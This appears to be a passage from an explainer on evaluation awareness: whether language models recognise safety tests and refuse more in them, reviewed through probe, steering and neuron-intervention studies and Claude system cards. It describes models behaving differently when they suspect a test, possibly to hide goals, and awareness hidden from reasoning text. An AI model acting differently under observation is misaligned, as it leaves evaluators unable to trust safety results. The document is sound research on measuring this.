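For a more realistic test, the researchers used real biographies and the activations of three language models, but simulated the behaviour so that it depended only on gender and occupation level. The method scored 0.91 with DistilBERT, 0.80 with Qwen-7B and 0.86 with Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the two sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted the behaviour scored at most 0.49 in any layer. When the researchers chose the features using the true concepts, the best score was 0.76. Because the behaviour was simulated to fit the method's assumptions, these results show that the method can recover gender and occupation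 level from activations, but not that the language models use them to judge salaries.

The study also tested the method on real behaviour. The researchers divided prompts into three groups by how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to refuse them, and trained the method to find two concepts. In a plot of the results, harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts that only look harmful separated along the two axes, which the researchers interpreted as harmfulness and topic.

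These names are less certain than they may appear from the plot. The three sets came from different collections, which may differ in style or format, and the researchers had no known concepts to compare with the axes. They acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether single changes suffice in real data. They did not change either concept inside Llama. A stronger test would vary harm while holding topic and format fixed, then swap the proposed harmfulness component between prompts and check whether refusals change as predicted.

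## A full example: does awareness of being tested make a model refuse?

Developers test a language model by sending it harmful requests and counting refusals. If the model refuses partly because it recognises a test, it will refuse less often in ordinary use, and the test will overstate its safety. Suppose recognising a test raises the probability of refusal by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the model recognises half of the test prompts but mistakes 10% of real requests for tests. The test then overstates the refusal rate by (0.5 − 0.1) × 20 = 8 percentage points.

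Evaluators already face this problem. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that awareness of the tests partly explained the model's low rate of deception. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the safety report released with the model), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempt a model into blackmail and other crimes because the model often said it was being tested.

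Researchers say a model has evaluation awareness when its activations or outputs distinguish tests from ordinary use. The term does not imply consciousness.

### Drawing the graph

Five variables are enough for a first graph:

- H: how harmful the request is.
- C: cues that make the prompt look like a test, such as an unusually tidy scenario.
- R: internal recognition, meaning activations that represent "this is a test".
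- T: stated recognition, meaning a sentence in the model's written reasoning that says the request may be a test.
- Y: refusal.

The cues affect R, and R affects T. Both R and T may affect Y. T can affect Y because the model generates its answer from everything already written, including its own reasoning. H affects Y directly, since developers train models to refuse harmful requests whether or not anyone is testing them. H probably affects R too, because openly harmful requests are more common in safety tests than in ordinary use. That makes H a confounder of recognition and refusal.

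*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On SorryBench, a benchmark of 440 potentially unsafe requests, the model refused in 93.5% of the 108 runs whose reasoning mentioned a test, and in 56.5% of a comparison set of runs whose reasoning did not. This raw gap of 37 percentage points could arise because the most harmful requests make the model both suspect a test and refuse.

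The order of events is uncertain too. A model that is already likely to refuse may write that the user is probably testing its guidelines. The activations that lead to refusal would then also cause T.

Changing the cues in the prompt avoids both problems for the first part of the graph. Feng and colleagues ran QwQ-32B on 100 tasks from another benchmark, with eight test-like cues either all present or all absent. The model's reasoning recognised a safety test in 18.7% of runs with the cues and 1.0% without them. They report awareness but not refusal for this comparison, so it supports the arrows from C to T but doesn't test the last step, to refusal.

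### What probes find

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for R in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. For each layer, they computed a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts that other researchers had written. One pair contrasts "You are talking to a real user" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They used the direction to distinguish real ChatGPT conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model.

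The conversations and the benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that the direction is unlikely to depend on such features, because they are the same within each of the 16 pairs. But the two sets of test prompts could still differ along that direction for reasons unrelated to evaluation. In Nemotron, the largest model, the probe worked well on the last token of the prompt only in the earliest layers, which suggests that it was detecting wording. Averaging over all tokens also gave some separation in the middle layers.

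Heidari and colleagues then compared R with T. Each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 scored each output from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test). The rank correlation between this score and the probe's score stayed below 0.19 in absolute value for every model and layer. It was higher than the best result from random directions in only two of the six models, and by small margins (0.188 compared with 0.134, and 0.159 compared with 0.124).

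This is weak evidence that recognising a test and saying so are unrelated, because at least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. If 6% of outputs score above 0, even a probe that ranks all of them first has a rank correlation of only about 0.41. All the prompts also came from one benchmark, so the comparison could not show whether the probe predicts the difference in stated awareness between tests and real conversations.

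A better check needs a label for whether the model recognises a test, and that label can't come from the prompt's source or the reasoning text. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created one by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it treats a prompt as a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning.

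They then tried to predict the sign from activations just before the reasoning began. A direction from the same 16 pairs did no better than chance on three of four sets of prompts, with AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.49. It scored 0.93 on the fourth, but the prompt's first word predicted the sign even better on that set. The best of the other methods, which translates activations into likely words, had a median AUROC of 0.72.

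Although the direction could not predict the sign of awareness, adding it to the activations changed how often the sign appeared. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0% to 40.8% when Donnelly and colleagues steered towards evaluation and fell to 0.2% when they steered towards deployment.

The section sign may be a poor label for the kind of recognition that matters for refusal. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so it seems to follow exam-like formatting. On 14.0% of HarmBench prompts, the model's reasoning before the extra training suggested that the user was testing it, which was far more often than it mentioned an exam-like question. Across all the benchmarks, the sign was slightly less common on prompts where the earlier reasoning had included this kind of suspicion.

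### What steering shows

Heidari and colleagues also steered four of their models towards the evaluation side of the direction. On the 0 to 3 scale, the average score for stated awareness rose by up to 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and often produced empty outputs. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero.

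So something along this direction can cause T, but it may not be R. The prompt pairs contain phrases such as "AI evaluator", and adding the difference between the paired prompts may just introduce evaluation as a topic. The strongest shifts were as long as the average activation vector, which is much larger than a typical change between two similar prompts. The study did not measure refusal, so it did not test the arrows into Y.

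We also can't be sure which concept a vector carries when it raises measured awareness. A model might behave differently in a test to hide its goals (scheming) or because it tends to give people what they seem to want (sycophancy). In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20B with sparse autoencoder features related to each motive. The two groups of features raised measured awareness by similar amounts.

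Baek and colleagues measured awareness indirectly, by instructing the model to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, whenever it suspected a test. They scored how well the hints distinguished prompts written in the style of AI researchers from prompts in an ordinary style. The steering experiment shows that a rise in this score is not enough to distinguish scheming from sycophancy. It does not show that sycophancy is the true cause, because it covered one model and ten features per group, and the researchers had chosen them based on the features' responses to a handful of example prompts. Baek and colleagues say that scheming remains possible.

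The effect of telling the model that it is not in a test depends on the wording, so this intervention is less clean than it might seem. When Baek and colleagues told several models that they were deployed, the models still classified between 15% and 55% of interactions as tests. Donnelly and colleagues found that a statement about deployment usually had little effect on the rate of their section sign, whereas a statement that the interaction was not an evaluation cut that rate to below 1% on every set of prompts.

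### Why a joint change is ambiguous

Suppose a researcher steers a model away from "this is a test", and both stated awareness and refusal fall. Two explanations predict these changes. The vector may have weakened R, which made refusal less likely. But the vector may also overlap with a direction that controls refusal, like the confounded steering vectors in the restaurant example, and lower refusal even if R has no effect on it.

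Such an overlap is plausible. Feng and colleagues cite research in which steering vectors for quite different properties changed how often jailbreaks succeeded because they overlapped with a refusal direction.

Their own results on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require tools, show that refusal and stated awareness are only loosely connected. Steering QwQ-32B with the 16 prompt pairs lowered refusal from 31.0% to 23.1%, but stated awareness only from 14.0% to 11.0%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.073). Intervening on individual neurons instead lowered refusal by about the same amount, to 22.3%, but almost eliminated stated awareness, at 1.5%. If refusal fell mainly because stated awareness fell, the second intervention should have lowered refusal much more than the first.

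### Splitting the fall in refusal

Feng and colleagues used the neuron intervention to estimate how much of the fall passes through each route. They selected neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity differs between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning, and held those neurons at a fixed, typical level. The intervention could lower refusal in three ways:

1. The reasoning no longer contains a statement about a test, so the answer cannot build on one.
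2. Internal recognition becomes weaker, whether or not the model would have stated it.
3. The same neurons also contribute directly to the activations that produce refusal, and this contribution changes.

To separate these routes, the researchers compared three conditions on the same questions: no intervention (A), the neuron intervention (B), and a version of it that preserved the usual contribution along an estimated refusal direction (C). If ρ is the refusal rate in each condition, then

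ρ_B − ρ_A = (ρ_C − ρ_A) + (ρ_B − ρ_C).

The second bracket measures the third route, because B and C differ only in the refusal component. The researchers split the first bracket by whether the reasoning had mentioned a test in condition A. They attributed the change to the first route in runs that had mentioned one, and to the second route and any other internal effects combined in the remaining runs.

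With 10,000 neurons, for example, the refusal rates were 59.7% in A, 54.0% in B and 57.3% in C. Preserving the refusal component recovered 3.3 of the 5.7 percentage points lost. The table gives each route's share of the fall, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Neurons | Fall in refusal | Stated awareness | Internal recognition and other changes | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
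| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

Text that states awareness explains 4% to 10% of the fall, and the refusal component explains about half. These estimates come from one model on one benchmark, and those for 5,000 neurons are too uncertain to be very useful.

#### The share for stated awareness

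The 4% to 10% figure is an upper bound, because the intervention also weakened internal recognition in the runs that had mentioned a test. But the share is small partly because only about 8% of runs mentioned one. With 20,000 neurons, 5% of the 9.3-point fall came from those runs, which means that refusal fell by between 5 and 6 points within them. The same calculation gives about 5 points for the other runs. Refusal fell by similar amounts in both groups, as we would expect if losing the statement itself made little difference. In some other combinations of model and benchmark that Feng and colleagues studied, up to 51.8% of runs stated awareness, so the text could account for a larger share there if it has any effect.

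The researchers ran two further tests of the text's role. In the first, they kept only questions where the reasoning did not mention a test either before or after the intervention. Intervening on 30,000 neurons still lowered refusal on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, although there was no statement to remove. Intervening on an equal number of random neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, lowered it only to 54.5%.

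In the second, they took the 108 runs that mentioned a test, restarted each one just after the first sentence that did so, and applied the intervention only from there. Refusal fell by at most 2.2 points. That sentence may sustain refusal once the model has written it. But the model refused in about 95% of these runs anyway, and Feng and colleagues say they cannot detect a small effect so close to the maximum.

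Earlier experiments edited the reasoning text directly. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and others in which inserting or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open models. They also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and others in which similar edits changed how often models took covert actions. The text's role may therefore depend on the behaviour, so if only a small share of the effect on refusal passes through the text, the share for deception could still be different.

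#### The share for the refusal component

The model's weights give separate evidence for the third route. Feng and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's output aligns with the refusal direction in its layer. Strong alignment was four to six times as common among the selected neurons as among random ones. Still, only 111 of 30,000 neurons were strongly aligned, so a small minority may account for much of the effect.

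The estimate of about half assumes that the refusal direction captures everything in the neurons' output that directly affects refusal, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not. Whatever it misses counts towards internal recognition in the table, even if it has nothing to do with recognising a test. The shares also depend on the choice of direction. They were 35% and 55% when Feng and colleagues used one direction for all layers instead of a separate one for each.

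The order of the comparison could also matter. The difference between B and C measures the refusal component's effect after the intervention has weakened recognition. If that effect is different when recognition is intact, the split changes, just as a mediated share can depend on the direction of patching. The researchers could check this by changing only the refusal component of the neurons' output.

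The third route is harder to interpret. If the neurons detect tests and promote refusal when they do, this route is how recognition causes refusal in QwQ-32B, and about half of the fall is an effect of awareness after all. But if the neurons also respond to harmful content, holding them fixed removes information about harm, and refusal may fall for a reason unrelated to tests.

The selection of neurons does not settle this, because all the sentences came from reasoning about harmful tasks. Only 3 of the 147 sentences that mentioned a test contained explicit refusal wording, so the neurons probably did not just detect refusal. Of 20 top-ranked neurons that Feng and colleagues inspected, nine mainly promoted words such as "test", one promoted words such as "refuse" and "avoid", and about five had no clear theme. They accept that some neurons may represent several things at once. A more direct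 check would keep the harmful request fixed, add or remove the test cues, and measure whether the neurons' contribution to refusal changes.

#### The remainder

The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit on the part of the effect that passes through internal recognition without the measured refusal component. It also includes any general disruption from the intervention, because the calculation does not subtract the effect of intervening on random neurons. On questions where the model did not state awareness of being tested, intervening on 10,000 random neurons lowered refusal by 1.4 points, compared with 5.5 for the selected neurons. Intervening on 20,000 random neurons did not lower it at all.

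To check whether the intervention weakened recognition, Feng and colleagues used a separate probe that distinguished testing from deployment texts with an AUROC of 0.81. Intervening on 30,000 neurons lowered the probe's score on the prompts by 1.98, but intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the change may therefore reflect a general disturbance of the activations, and weaker recognition could account for all of the rest or almost none of it. The intervention did not greatly lower the model's scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, though the researchers used only about 100 questions from each.

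With 20,000 neurons held fixed, stated awareness disappeared on SorryBench, and the share of requests that QwQ-32B refused fell from about 60% to about 50%. Even if the entire fall were due to awareness, most refusals would have another cause. The effect of awareness could still be larger than this fall, because the intervention may have left some internal recognition in place.

### What developers report

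Developers have done similar experiments on more capable models whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These features were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's stated awareness of being tested fell substantially, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that the researchers also steered the model using contrasting pairs of prompts that described a scenario as fictional or real.

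The experiment does not establish Baek and colleagues' suggestion that the model's good test results came from awareness of its situation rather than genuine alignment. A feature for suspicious content or AI safety may make a model cautious whether or not it recognises a test, and suppressing the feature would then increase bad behaviour directly. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need to preserve the features' direct contribution to caution and make a comparison like the one between B and C.

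Feng and colleagues cite the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 as further evidence that this kind of steering reduces refusal. They offer the shared refusal component as an explanation, but they tested it only in QwQ-32B.

The system cards also show why a model's mentions of testing are a poor measure of whether it internally recognises a test. The Opus 4.5 card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which compared an early version of the model with Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.5 mentioned testing in 17.1% of runs, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the institute asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was 2% to 3% more accurate at distinguishing tests from deployment.

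The difference was larger for the next model. Donnelly and colleagues report the institute's results from the Opus 4.6 card, in which spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% while the detection rate when asked rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Someone who tracked only spontaneous mentions would have thought that awareness was declining. The detection rate can also mislead, because the question may prompt a judgement that the model did not make while doing the task.

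By June 2026, stated awareness had risen again. In the summary of the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic describes it as significantly higher than in earlier models, and says the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic describes the effects on behaviour so far as only modest, but does not link that judgement in the summary to a particular intervention or behaviour, so it does not show that the effect of awareness has shrunk since the Sonnet 4.5 result in 2025.

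An artificial scenario also remains artificial when the model's awareness of being tested is suppressed. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* warns that even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived tests would probably not justify confidence about behaviour in the real world, and calls for fully realistic tests of the most important uses.

How much a test overstates safety also depends on how often the model mistakes real use for a test. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's expectation that refusing on suspicion of a test is "likely to be rare in deployment". If so, refusals that depend on such suspicion will mostly occur in tests, and safety scores will be too high. Other models may differ. Before its extra training, the model that Donnelly and colleagues studied suggested the user was testing it in 9.5% of real conversations, compared with 14.0% of HarmBench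 prompts. But those conversations came from a public collection that includes jailbreak attempts, so some users may really have been testing the model.
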